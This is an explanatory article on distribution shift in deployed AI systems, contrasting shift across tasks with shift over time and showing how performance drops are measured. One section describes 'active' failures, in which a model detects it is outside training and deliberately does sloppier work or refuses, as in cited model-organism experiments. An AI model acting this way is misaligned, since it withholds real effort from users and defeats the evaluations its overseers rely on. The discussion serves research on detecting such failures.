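# Distribution shift in deployed AI systems: shift across tasks and shift over time

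## How AI models are trained, and why deployment data differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Every deployed system encounters some distribution shift. Customers use a released language model for tasks that its training left out (lateral shift), and they use it after the date its training data ends (temporal shift). Either shift breaks the assumption, which nearly all ordinary testing relies on, that test data and deployment data have the same distribution.

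### Independent draws from one distribution

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) traces machine learning back to the simple trick of splitting data into a training set and a test set. Developers fit the model to the training set and score it on the test set, which played no part in the fitting. The score is a guide to future performance only if every example, in both sets and in later use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, a condition called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). If x is an input (a photograph, a prompt) and y is the correct output, P(x, y) is the distribution over pairs. "Identically distributed" means that every pair comes from the same P, and "independent" means that one pair carries no information about the next. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018)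 gives time-ordered data as a case where independence fails. In weather data, for example, a hot Tuesday makes a hot Wednesday more likely.

Developers want to know the risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], which is the loss ℓ of a model f averaged over the whole of P. They don't have the whole of P, so they compute the empirical risk, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is the average over n examples. On the training set this average is too low, because f was chosen to minimize it. By contrast, Raschka, in *Lecture 9* of an introductory course, lists test error as an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, so long as the choice of model did not depend on the test sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, implies that for losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the test error differs from the risk by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 test examples,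 the chance of a difference of more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand.

That guarantee is strong but narrow. It no longer holds once developers start tuning to the test score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes competition teams that keep adjusting their entries to the public leaderboard, so their scores keep rising while true performance does not. The guarantee also covers only average performance. Suppose a model fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 100,000 draws from P. A test set of 10,000 will contain no such input about nine times in ten, and the test score will still be accurate because such a rare failure barely affects the average. If one in twenty inputs in deployment is of that kind, the error rate will rise by about five percentage points, with no sign of the problem in the test results.

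When the two distributions differ, researchers usually hope to account for the shift by adding a term to the error bound. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the aim as bounding the error on the target distribution (deployment) by the error on the source distribution (training) and a measure of the shift between them. A developer can estimate the source error before release, but measuring the shift requires deployment data, most of which arrive afterwards.

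Some restriction on how the data can shift is necessary. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with an absurd case in which the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A classifier that was 95% accurate would become 5% accurate, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change.

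Real systems break the assumption for more mundane reasons. The same textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could get samples from sick patients fairly easily, but for healthy comparisons it asked students on a university campus to donate. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, so it would have been of little use on actual patients. Data can also shift over time without any sampling mistake. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter catches the old ones, and a recommendation system keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Deployment can itself cause the shift. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts approving loans on that basis, applicants will buy Oxfords and the pattern will disappear.

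### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y). In each of the three standard forms of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is used to sort cartoons, which look different even though a cartoon cat is still a cat. In principle, developers can correct for the change by giving each training example the weight β(x) = P_deploy(x)/P_train(x). If cartoons make up 10% of the training pictures and 50% of the pictures in use, each training cartoon counts five times. If the training set has no cartoons, the method fails because the weight would have to be infinite and there are no cartoons to apply it to. The same problem arises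 when a language model is given a kind of task missing from its training, so it has to rely on what it learned from other tasks.

In label shift, sometimes called prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, flu patients have much the same symptoms in July as in January, but a far larger share of coughing patients have flu in January, so a diagnostic model fitted to summer patients will miss cases in winter. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle, and some changes are both. If every picture in a collection is clearly of a cat or a dog, adding more dog pictures causes both covariate and label shift.

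In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input should now get a different output. A photograph of a pair of jeans might deserve the label "fashionable" one year and "dated" a few years later. Definitions vary slightly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* requires P(x) to stay fixed, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows it to change too. The latter also ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system because, as the swapped cats and dogs illustrate, no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Any remedy therefore has to include a later round of learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

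All three forms describe what changes in the data, not why it changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this style of classification "mechanistic", in contrast to a causal one. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes, *distribution shift*, list changes over time, across environments and across subgroups separately, as properties mostly independent of the three forms. Over a single year, for example, a coding assistant encounters libraries with new names, which is a change in P(x). A larger share of the bugs it has to diagnose may be security holes, which is a change in P(y). A function call that was correct under last year's version of a library may be wrong under this year's, which is a change in P(y|x). Knowing that a shift occurred over time or across tasks is therefore not enough to identify which of the three forms it takes.

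### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model assigns a text of T tokens the probability ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and training raises the logarithm of that probability on the training text (RLHF Book, *Definitions & Background*). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

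A model's training text has to end at some date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The model's knowledge was thus two to three months out of date on the day of its release, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the summary of training for the model's successor.

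Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the form of a good answer, from preference tuning, which optimizes against a learned judge, and from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result. Developers choose the examples and tasks for all three methods from what they have, and for reinforcement learning they can use only tasks they can score. There is no reason to expect this selection to resemble a random sample of what customers will ask for.

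In reinforcement learning, a *policy*, π(y|x), gives the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x. In a language model, the trained network is the policy, and training makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

A *reward* is a number that scores a response or, for an agent that works in many steps, an action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the expected reward.

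An *automatically checkable reward* comes from a program that verifies the result. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the known one. For a coding task, it runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that the checker can also be a model, for instance one that judges whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. This makes the category less clear-cut than its name suggests.

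A *learned reward model* is a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Human raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the network learns from their choices to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is modeled as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one response scores two points higher than another, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is about 88%. A reward model can score responses that have no simple check, such as essays or advice, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong.

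Post-training raises E[r(x, y)], where the prompts x come from the developer's own collection and the responses y come from the policy. The developer wants a high E[v(x, y)], where the prompts come from deployment and v is the real worth of the response. Training therefore substitutes the developer's prompts for deployment prompts and r for v. Agents add a complication because their later inputs depend on their earlier actions. For example, an agent may edit a file and read it again ten steps later. A small difference at the start of a job can therefore lead the agent into situations that never arose in training.

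The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do impressively in controlled tests before release but worse in real conditions. The report also attributes part of this gap to contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. Contamination is separate from distribution shift because it inflates test scores even if deployment looks just like the test.

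### Passive and active generalisation failures

Two models can lose the same number of points under the same shift for quite different reasons. One is passive generalisation failure, in which a model performs poorly on new data because it never learned what that data requires. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a face detector that worked well on all benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image, because the training set contained no such pictures.

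In an active generalisation failure, a model behaves poorly on new data that it has the ability to handle well, because something in it responds to the difference from the training data. For example, a coding agent might carefully fix bugs in tasks that resemble its training suite but do sloppy work on equally hard bugs from a live customer, because some process inside it has detected that they are not training tasks. If training rewarded thorough work only in tasks of a certain format, a learned association between format and thoroughness would be enough to cause this, without anything like intent.

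It is unclear how common active failures are in current models, but some models have one ingredient for them: they can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for that report. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

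A drop in accuracy, such as from 90% on the test set to 60% in use, cannot show whether the model lacks the skill for a third of the new tasks or has the skill and does not apply it. Researchers have to intervene to tell the two apart. For example, they can reword the customer's request to the coding agent so that it looks like a training task. The score should recover if the unfamiliar format was suppressing the skill, but change little if the agent lacks it. The rewording or other change must not alter what the task demands. Shrinking the close-ups would probably restore the face detector's accuracy too, even though its failure was passive. Researchers can also look directly for the process that suppresses the skill, by disrupting parts of the model's internal activity and checking whether performance recovers.

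### Models that change while in use

So far, this section has treated training and deployment as two periods separated by a release date. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this arrangement batch learning and contrasts it with online learning, in which a model repeatedly makes a prediction, receives the outcome, and updates. Commercial language models now fall between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the stages of development often overlap, and that developers keep released systems up to date through continual fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts.

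The line between training and deployment is not always sharp. "Training" usually implies that the model's parameters are changing and that its mistakes do little harm, while "deployment" implies that the parameters are fixed and that mistakes affect real people. A model that works for customers by day and learns from that work overnight fits both descriptions in part, because its parameters keep changing and its mistakes affect customers. It still faces distribution shift, since each day's jobs arrive after the latest update and may differ in kind from the jobs that update included. After release, the size of the shift depends on how fast the incoming work changes compared with how often the developer retrains, and on which jobs the developer uses for retraining.

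## Shift across tasks and shift over time: definitions and differences

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on Python tasks, the newest of them from March. If a law firm asks the assistant to draft a lease that same month, the request falls outside the training data because it is a different kind of task, which is called lateral shift. If a programmer asks it to repair a Python script in September, the request falls outside the training data because it comes six months after the newest training task, which is called temporal shift.

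"Lateral" and "temporal" are terms from alignment research, and their usage has not settled. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, but use the terms "task coverage" and "temporal context". "Temporal context" is a little narrower than temporal shift, because it refers to information in the prompt about when the task arose. Temporal shift also includes cases where the prompt has no such information but the right answer changes between March and September.

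### Gaps in task coverage

Besides checkable coding problems and rated chats, post-training might include conversations with simulated users and some of the company's own programming work, which a rough reward model scores. Customers' work is still far more varied than this training. Some tasks are left out because they are hard to grade or private, or because there are too many kinds to cover.

Leases illustrate how these obstacles differ. No unit test exists for a lease, and a bad clause may look fine until a dispute two years later, so a developer could have thousands of drafting requests and no reliable way to score the drafts. Privacy causes the opposite problem. A law firm may know exactly which drafts were good, because a partner corrected them, but it won't share its clients' documents. Other leases, such as those for farmland, fishing rights or space on a radio mast, are a problem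 because they are rare. A developer could probably obtain and grade examples of any one kind, but each is so rare that nobody bothers. More money would help a good deal with the rare leases and much less with the confidential ones.

A lateral gap can occur within a single profession. A model might do well on the machine-learning engineering tasks in its training suite but badly on those that come up while it works with a person. A training suite usually supplies a complete specification and an automatic test, whereas a person may give incomplete instructions and then change their mind. For this example to count as a lateral shift, "type of task" has to cover the setting of the work as well as its subject.

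### Signs of when a task arose

The engineering example can also show shift over time. A model might do well on a company's internal machine-learning engineering tasks from before some cutoff date and poorly on later ones, even if the team, the codebase and the format of the requests stayed the same.

Both engineering examples originally illustrated active generalisation failures, in which the model has the skill and something in it responds to the difference. Either failure could equally be passive. For example, the team may have moved to a framework after the cutoff date that the model never learned. An active failure over time requires some feature of the task indicating that it is recent.

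Tasks often contain features that indicate when they were created. The most obvious is a timestamp, which a developer can delete. An error message may also contain a library's version number. Even without these, the content of a task often indicates its date. A research project must have begun after the papers it builds on became available, and it probably began before other people published work that builds on it. Tasks inside an AI company may be even easier to date, since the prompt can include weeks of code history and recent experimental results.

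If the September script calls an unfamiliar function from a library that the assistant otherwise knows well, that suggests the script is newer than the training data, even if the model does not work out the exact date. The conference version of Barzdukas and colleagues' paper, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, describes the general worry behind both kinds of shift, which is that a model may learn cues that separate training from deployment and change its behaviour accordingly. Such cues could include an unfamiliar kind of document or an unfamiliar function.

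### A grid of tasks and dates

Let d be the type of task and t the date on which it arises. P(d, t) is then the share of deployment requests that are of type d and arrive at date t. The full distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y is a weighted sum over types and dates:

P(x, y) = Σ P(d, t) · P(x, y | d, t)

A grid can show both kinds of shift, with a row for each type of task and a column for each month. The assistant's training data fill only the Python row, through March. Legal drafting in March is in a different row, so it is a shift across tasks. Python in September is in the same row but six columns past the end of the data, so it is a shift over time. Legal drafting in September involves both shifts.

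A cell can be empty even if the training data includes other cells in its row and column. If the company had also bought a batch of leases from 2019, the training data would include legal drafting and work from March, but still no legal drafting from March. Checking that the data includes some legal work and some recent work is therefore not enough to show that it includes recent legal work.

Lateral shift affects some of the requests a deployed system receives, while temporal shift affects all of them. Suppose that training covered only Python, and that 60% of the requests in September are for Python and 40% are for legal drafting. Task coverage, the share of deployment tasks that training represents, is 60%, but every September request is later than the training data. Temporal shift is often too slight to make a difference. For example, sorting a list is the same job in September as it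 was in March. If customers never changed what they asked for, the lateral gap would stay the same, but the temporal gap would keep growing as the training data aged.

How much harm a move to the right does depends on the task. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes the related point that "in distribution" and "out of distribution" are too coarse as categories. Its example is a network that has learned from pictures of forks with three to five tines and is then shown a fork with six. The training set has close matches for the fork's material, overall shape, lighting and viewing angle, but none for its number of tines. The network is quite likely to get it wrong, and even people might wonder whether it is really a fork. The September script similarly has close matches for its language, length and difficulty, but none for its date. The date matters little for sorting a list, but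 for calling a library that has just changed, it matters as much as the number of tines does for the fork.

The most important difference is what the developer can do about an empty cell. In March, the company can start to fill the legal row by paying lawyers to write drafting requests and grade the results, and by licensing old documents. This would be slow and expensive, and some files would stay private permanently, but the tasks exist and someone could in principle sample them.

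A developer cannot collect all of September's Python tasks in March, however much it spends, because some of them depend on software that nobody has written yet. It can guess at those tasks from a library's published plans or a test release. Training on the guesses may well help, but they are samples from a forecast, not from September's distribution. The developer can also wait and train in September, but it will not yet have October's tasks.

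### Why reweighting old data cannot fill an empty cell

If the new data are missing, a natural idea is to reweight the old data, as developers can do for covariate shift. With the weight written as w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), the method rests on a short piece of algebra. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on input x. The average loss on new data is

Σ p_new(x) · ℓ(x)

If we multiply and divide each term by p_old(x), this becomes

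Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x)

which is an average over old data, and the developer can estimate it. But the step involves dividing by p_old(x), so it is valid only if p_old(x) is above zero wherever p_new(x) is above zero. This is the *overlap condition*. The earlier example of a training set without cartoons broke it, and so does a training set without leases.

Nothing warns the developer that the condition has failed. A program that computes the weighted average goes through only the old examples, and since none of them is a lease, it leaves leases out without ever dividing by zero. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's training tasks are short scripts and 10% are data analysis, while the requests that arrive in March are 45% scripts, 15% data analysis and 40% legal drafting. Each script gets a weight of 0.5 and each data analysis a weight of 1.5. Suppose also that the assistant fails on 4% of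 scripts, 10% of data analyses and half of the legal drafts. The true failure rate is 23.3%, but the weighted estimate is 3.3%.

The one sign that the old data doesn't cover everything is that the weights average 0.6 instead of 1. The missing 0.4 is exactly the share of requests for legal drafting. Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this sign and still gives an estimate of only 5.5%.

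A nearly empty cell is not much better than an empty one. If one training task in 10,000 is a lease and leases make up 40% of requests, the overlap condition holds, but each lease gets a weight of 4,000. In a sample of 10,000 tasks with a single lease, that one document accounts for 40% of the estimate. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about six, so the developer's 10,000 examples provide roughly the precision of six.

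For temporal shift, whether the condition holds depends on what x includes. If x includes each prompt's date, no September prompt could have occurred in March, so p_old(x) is zero for all of them and reweighting is useless. If the developer removes the dates, many September prompts could also have occurred in March, so reweighting can correct for a change in their proportions, such as a rise in data analysis over the summer. It still can't help with prompts that mention a library released in July.

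Reweighting can also fail under concept shift, even when the overlap condition holds. If a library update changes the correct answer to a prompt, the weight p_new(x)/p_old(x) does not reflect the change because it depends only on the inputs. The reweighted data would still contain the old answer, which is now wrong.

An empty cell is a problem for training as well as testing. Two policies might respond identically to every Python task up to March, while one also drafts careful leases and the other refuses to draft any. Both score the same on every training task, so no weighting of those tasks can give the careful one a higher score. Barzdukas and colleagues make the more general point that in reinforcement learning, the policies that earn the most reward in training may behave very differently, and perhaps much worse, on inputs that the training distribution leaves out.

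A model may still do well in an empty cell. The assistant's pretraining data included many contracts, so it may draft a good lease. Post-training on Python gives the developer no direct evidence either way.

### Different remedies

It is useful to separate the two shifts because they have different remedies. The remedies for lateral shift are reward signals that still work on hard-to-grade tasks and training on a broad range of tasks. For temporal shift, they are hiding date cues and retraining frequently. Barzdukas and colleagues recommend similar remedies, but conditionally. If failures of task coverage turn out to be reasonably likely, they want AI companies to invest more in ways of giving reliable training signals on arbitrary tasks. If failures of temporal context turn out to be reasonably likely, they want companies to take steps such as minimizing the information about dates in prompts.

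Progress on one kind of shift can do little to reduce the other. Developers might find decent reward signals for every important kind of task, which would make shift across tasks manageable, but still find date cues hard to remove and frequent retraining too expensive. The coding assistant would then be as good at leases as at Python, but all of its training would stop in March, and by September it would be six months out of date on both.

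Shift across tasks could also remain large while shift over time becomes small. Some work, such as proposing high-level directions for AI safety research, might remain too vague to grade, while good engineering makes small hourly updates affordable. Developers could then keep temporal shift very small on the tasks they can grade. For example, an assistant could be up to date with that morning's Python library releases but still have had no training in legal drafting.

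These scenarios show that either problem could be solved without the other. They are not forecasts, and they make the remedies look more separate than they are. Frequent retraining on recent customer requests would also widen task coverage, but only if the company could score the leases that some customers request. Otherwise, a nightly update would keep adding new Python tasks and discarding the legal ones. Broad training may also help with shift over time, if a model that has worked with many libraries can more easily learn a new one from its documentation.

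The distinction is therefore most useful to a developer deciding what to fix. A company whose assistant does worse in September might spend heavily on faster retraining when the cause is that law firms have started using the product. Or it might build a grader for leases when its customers are mostly programmers using newer libraries.

### Is time just another domain?

One objection is that the distinction is unnecessary, because machine-learning researchers already study models that train on some domains and then have to work in others. If we define a domain as the pair (d, t), then September is a domain missing from the training data, just as legal drafting is. The formula for P(x, y) sums over both variables in the same way, and the overlap condition treats all empty cells alike.

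This is mathematically correct, and Barzdukas and colleagues' own experiments give it some support. They gave a small language model multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a label. In the task coverage experiment, the labels were "Distribution: A" to "Distribution: F". They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a mixture of behaviours, each of which was to answer questions under three of the labels and refuse under the other three. Reinforcement learning on A, D and F then raised accuracy under those labels to about 60%, while accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

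The temporal experiment replaced the letters with years, from 2024 to 2027. The model first learned behaviours in which it answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. It was then trained on questions labelled 2025, and later on questions labelled 2026. Each round improved accuracy on its own year, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. That zero is weak evidence, because every behaviour the model was first taught involved refusing 2027 questions.

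Both experiments produced active failures, because the underlying questions did not depend on the label. These failures were deliberately artificial. They show that active failures are possible, but not how often they arise in ordinary training. The experiments also show that a year can work as a cue in the same way as a letter, since this model treated "Year: 2027" like any other string of text.

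The two kinds of shift differ in what data a developer can train on in advance. In the first experiment, the developer could immediately add B, C and E to the training set. In the second, they could also write "Year: 2027" above some old questions and train on those, but only because the label is the sole difference between the years. A real September task may also involve a new library, new bugs and new correct answers, which a developer can't reproduce by putting a later date on a March task.

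The objection holds for a researcher who trains a model on data from 2023 and tests it on data from 2024, because the researcher already has both sets and can treat the year like any other domain. But a developer about to release a model has to act before the following year's data exist. This makes time different from other domains, and P(d, t) by itself does not express that difference.

### Mixed cases

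A second, harder objection is that many real shifts are both lateral and temporal, because new kinds of task appear over time. Suppose a law that takes effect in July requires landlords to attach an energy report to every lease, and in September a firm asks the assistant to write such a report. The shift is lateral because the training data contains no such task, and it is also temporal because the task did not exist until the law created it.

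The researchers who drew the distinction accept that the categories overlap and that some shifts may not fit well into either. For example, a malicious user might repeatedly reword an ordinary Python request until the assistant produces something harmful. The final wording may be unlike anything in training, but not because of the type of task or the date.

The overlap depends partly on how finely one divides tasks into rows. If "Python" is a single row, a script for a new library version is the same type of task at a later date. If each library version has its own row, the same script is a new type of task, so the finer division alone turns a temporal shift into a lateral one. If a single row covers all "writing text", even the lease is no longer a lateral shift.

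A more stable way to sort cases is to ask whether the developer could have collected the task, or one much like it, on the day the training data ended. The developer could have collected an ordinary lease, even if the request arrives in September, so broader training could have closed the gap. Only later data or a good guess would have helped with the energy report and the new library, whatever we call their rows, because neither could have been collected by that day. The leases from 2019 count as lateral shift, because the company could have bought newer ones. Some cases are still borderline. If parliament published a draft of the energy law in February, for example, the company could have prepared for some of the reports but not for the details that changed before July.

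This test also shows that lateral shift seldom occurs alone in deployment. The law firm in the opening example sent its request in the month the training data ended, but a commercial model usually reaches customers some months after its cutoff. A customer's first request for a lease is then both a new type of task and a later one. To isolate the effect of lateral shift, the developer would have to test the model on leases from before the cutoff.

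## Measuring how much of a performance drop each shift causes

A developer needs four numbers to divide a performance drop between lateral and temporal shift: the coding assistant's accuracy on Python from before its cutoff, Python from after it, leases from before it, and leases from after it. The usual ways of splitting data into training and test sets give only two of the four.

### Random, temporal and domain splits

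In a random split, the developer shuffles all the data and sets some aside for testing. The training and test sets then contain the same tasks from the same dates in the same proportions, so neither shift affects the score. A random split can also let a model score well by recognising individuals. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (Uka, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems that use sensors to tell whether a cow is lying or standing. If readings from the same cow are in both sets, the model can learn that cow's habits. The paper cites an earlier study in which the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by more than 50 percentage points when the test set contained only new animals.

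In a temporal split, the developer trains on data up to some date and tests on later data. *Drift Happens* (2026) extends this to a matrix, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. The performance drop measured by a temporal split combines the effect of the date with that of everything else that changed between the two periods, such as the arrival of new kinds of task.

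In a domain split, the developer trains on some types of task and tests on others. To isolate lateral shift, the developer has to draw both sets from the same dates, which usually means discarding data. *OT on the Map* (2026), for example, compares satellite images from different countries using only those from 2016 and 2017, out of a collection that spans 2002 to 2018.

Many tests change the date and the domain together. Uka and colleagues' models reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for lying and standing) of 0.94 within the 2024 data, but only 0.49 on 43 new cows in 2025. Both the cows and the year were new, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The 2025 herd also included 52 cows from the year before. Scores for those cows alone would have shown the effect of the year, at least for the model that used only collar sensors, because every animal wore them.

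### The two-by-two design

Suppose the developer measures all four cells and gets these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 90 | 86 |
| New tasks | 78 | 70 |

Accuracy drops 20 points in total, from 90 on trained tasks at the old date to 70 on new tasks at the new date. If the developer counts lateral shift first, accuracy goes from 90 to 78 and then to 70, so lateral shift accounts for 12 points and temporal shift for 8. If the developer counts temporal shift first, accuracy goes from 90 to 86 and then to 70, so temporal shift accounts for 4 points and lateral shift for 16. Lateral shift's share of the drop is therefore 60% or 80% depending on the order, and neither figure means much unless the developer states which order they used.

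The two orders disagree because the shifts interact. Lateral shift alone costs 12 points and temporal shift alone costs 4, which leaves 4 points that appear only when both are present:

(90 − 70) − (90 − 78) − (90 − 86) = 4

One option is to report the interaction separately, giving 12 points for lateral shift, 4 for temporal shift and 4 for the interaction. Another is to average the two orders, which gives 14 points for lateral shift and 6 for temporal shift. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide a performance drop among any number of changes in the data. In one test, the researchers removed some older patients from intensive care data from the Midwestern United States, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths, and applied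 it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. Adding more older patients to the training data shrank the gap in error between the two regions by 36.6%.

Zhang and colleagues reweight the data they have to estimate performance under combinations of changes they have not observed. This requires the data to include every kind of case that occurs after the shift (the overlap condition), and a task type missing from training violates that requirement. For shift across tasks, the developer therefore has to measure performance under each combination directly.

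*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the performance drop of an employment model, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, between changes in the inputs, P(x), and changes in how outcomes depend on those inputs, P(y|x). Either kind of change could come from new tasks or from later dates, so this division does not determine which remedy to choose.

For that choice, a developer can compare how much each fix would raise accuracy from the current 70%. If broader training brought the new tasks up to the level of the trained ones, accuracy would rise to 86%, a gain of 16 points. If retraining removed the effect of the date, accuracy would rise to 78%, a gain of 8 points. The two gains add up to 24 points, more than the total drop of 20, because both include the same 4 points of interaction. Adding them would therefore overstate the benefit of making both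 fixes.

The two shifts compound when their effects are measured in percentage points, but are close to independent when measured as multiples of the error rate. The error rates in the table are 10%, 22%, 14% and 30%. On the trained tasks, the later date multiplies errors by 1.4, and at the old date, the new tasks multiply them by 2.2. Multiplying the original 10% by both gives 30.8%, almost exactly the 30% the developer observed.

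The interaction is also hard to measure precisely, because its estimate combines the sampling errors of all four cells. With 1,000 independent tasks per cell, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the developer could not rule out an interaction of zero. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 5,700 tasks per cell.

### Shifts that compound

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, contains a real example with a very large interaction. One of its datasets consists of satellite images that a model has to sort into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The researchers trained an image classifier on 76,863 images from before 2013. They then tested it at new locations, on images from the same years and on images from 2016 onward. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but this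 hides a big difference between regions:

| | Before 2013 | 2016 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |

Accuracy falls by 29.1 points from older images of the Americas to newer images of Africa. Changing the region first raises accuracy by 7.7 points, and changing the date then lowers it by 36.8. A developer who tested only on older images would therefore have concluded that the model worked unusually well in Africa. Changing the date first lowers accuracy by only 5.7 points, and changing the region then lowers it by 23.4. The interaction between the two shifts is 31.1 points, more than the whole drop.

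The training set included images from Africa, but far fewer than from the Americas. Africa before 2013 is therefore a sparse cell in the grid rather than an empty one, so this only approximates lateral shift. Part of the drop may also reflect a different mix of buildings, since the African images include fewer recreational facilities and more single homes.

The benchmark's main measure for this dataset is accuracy in the worst region, which falls 26 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. As *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes, this measure reflects shift across both time and regions. The worst region was Europe in the older images and Africa in the newer ones, so the 26-point drop also compares two different regions. Accuracy in Africa alone fell by 36.8 points.

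Other image data suggest that the effect of time often depends on the type of task. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (2025) finds the largest shifts over time for human-made objects and the smallest for natural categories such as animal species. An estimate of temporal shift from one type of task may therefore be badly wrong for another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes looking for such differences by searching for subgroups above a minimum size whose performance has fallen by more than a set amount.

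### When one cell is missing

Sometimes researchers can fill only three of the four cells. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, studied a model at the University of Michigan's hospitals that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. They trained it on a research database, whose records go through extra processing and can arrive days late. In live use, the model had to read newer records through a faster and less complete data pipeline. The researchers ran it live from July 2020 to June 2021, and afterwards extracted the same patients' records from the research database. They could then compare two years with the same pipeline, and two pipelines in the same year:

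| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. The model's AUROC rose by 0.005 with time and fell by 0.016 with the change of pipeline, for a net loss of 0.011. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the loss was mainly due to the pipeline change, which they call infrastructure shift. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the 95% confidence interval for the net loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss.

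The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It worsened by 0.026 from the first column to the last, and 0.023 of that came with the later year. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but its probabilities became less accurate. So which cause looks larger depends on the measure and on the order in which the causes are counted.

The study has no live-pipeline data from 2019–20. Without that cell, there is only one possible order and no way to calculate an interaction.

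Simply comparing the research results with the live results a year later would have made infrastructure shift look like an effect of time, though it is neither lateral nor temporal. A language model could have the same problem if, for example, its developer tests it with one system prompt and set of tools and releases it with another.

### Shift in users' prompts

The closest evidence on language models comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Here, "shift" means a difference between the prompts used to fine-tune a model and the prompts it receives afterwards. Seegmiller and Preum used 479,000 opening prompts in English, with the replies, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the prompts by time, in twelve equal batches; by user, according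 to how early people joined and how much they wrote; and by location, in nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

For each of 192 pairings, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small open model. One copy was trained on data from the group that supplied the test prompts, and the other, mismatched copy on data from an earlier period, a different user group or a different place. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts. The table shows the results for the mismatched copy, averaged over three base models. The last column gives MAUVE, a measure of how similar two sets of text are. Random samples of the prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96.

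| Type of shift | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

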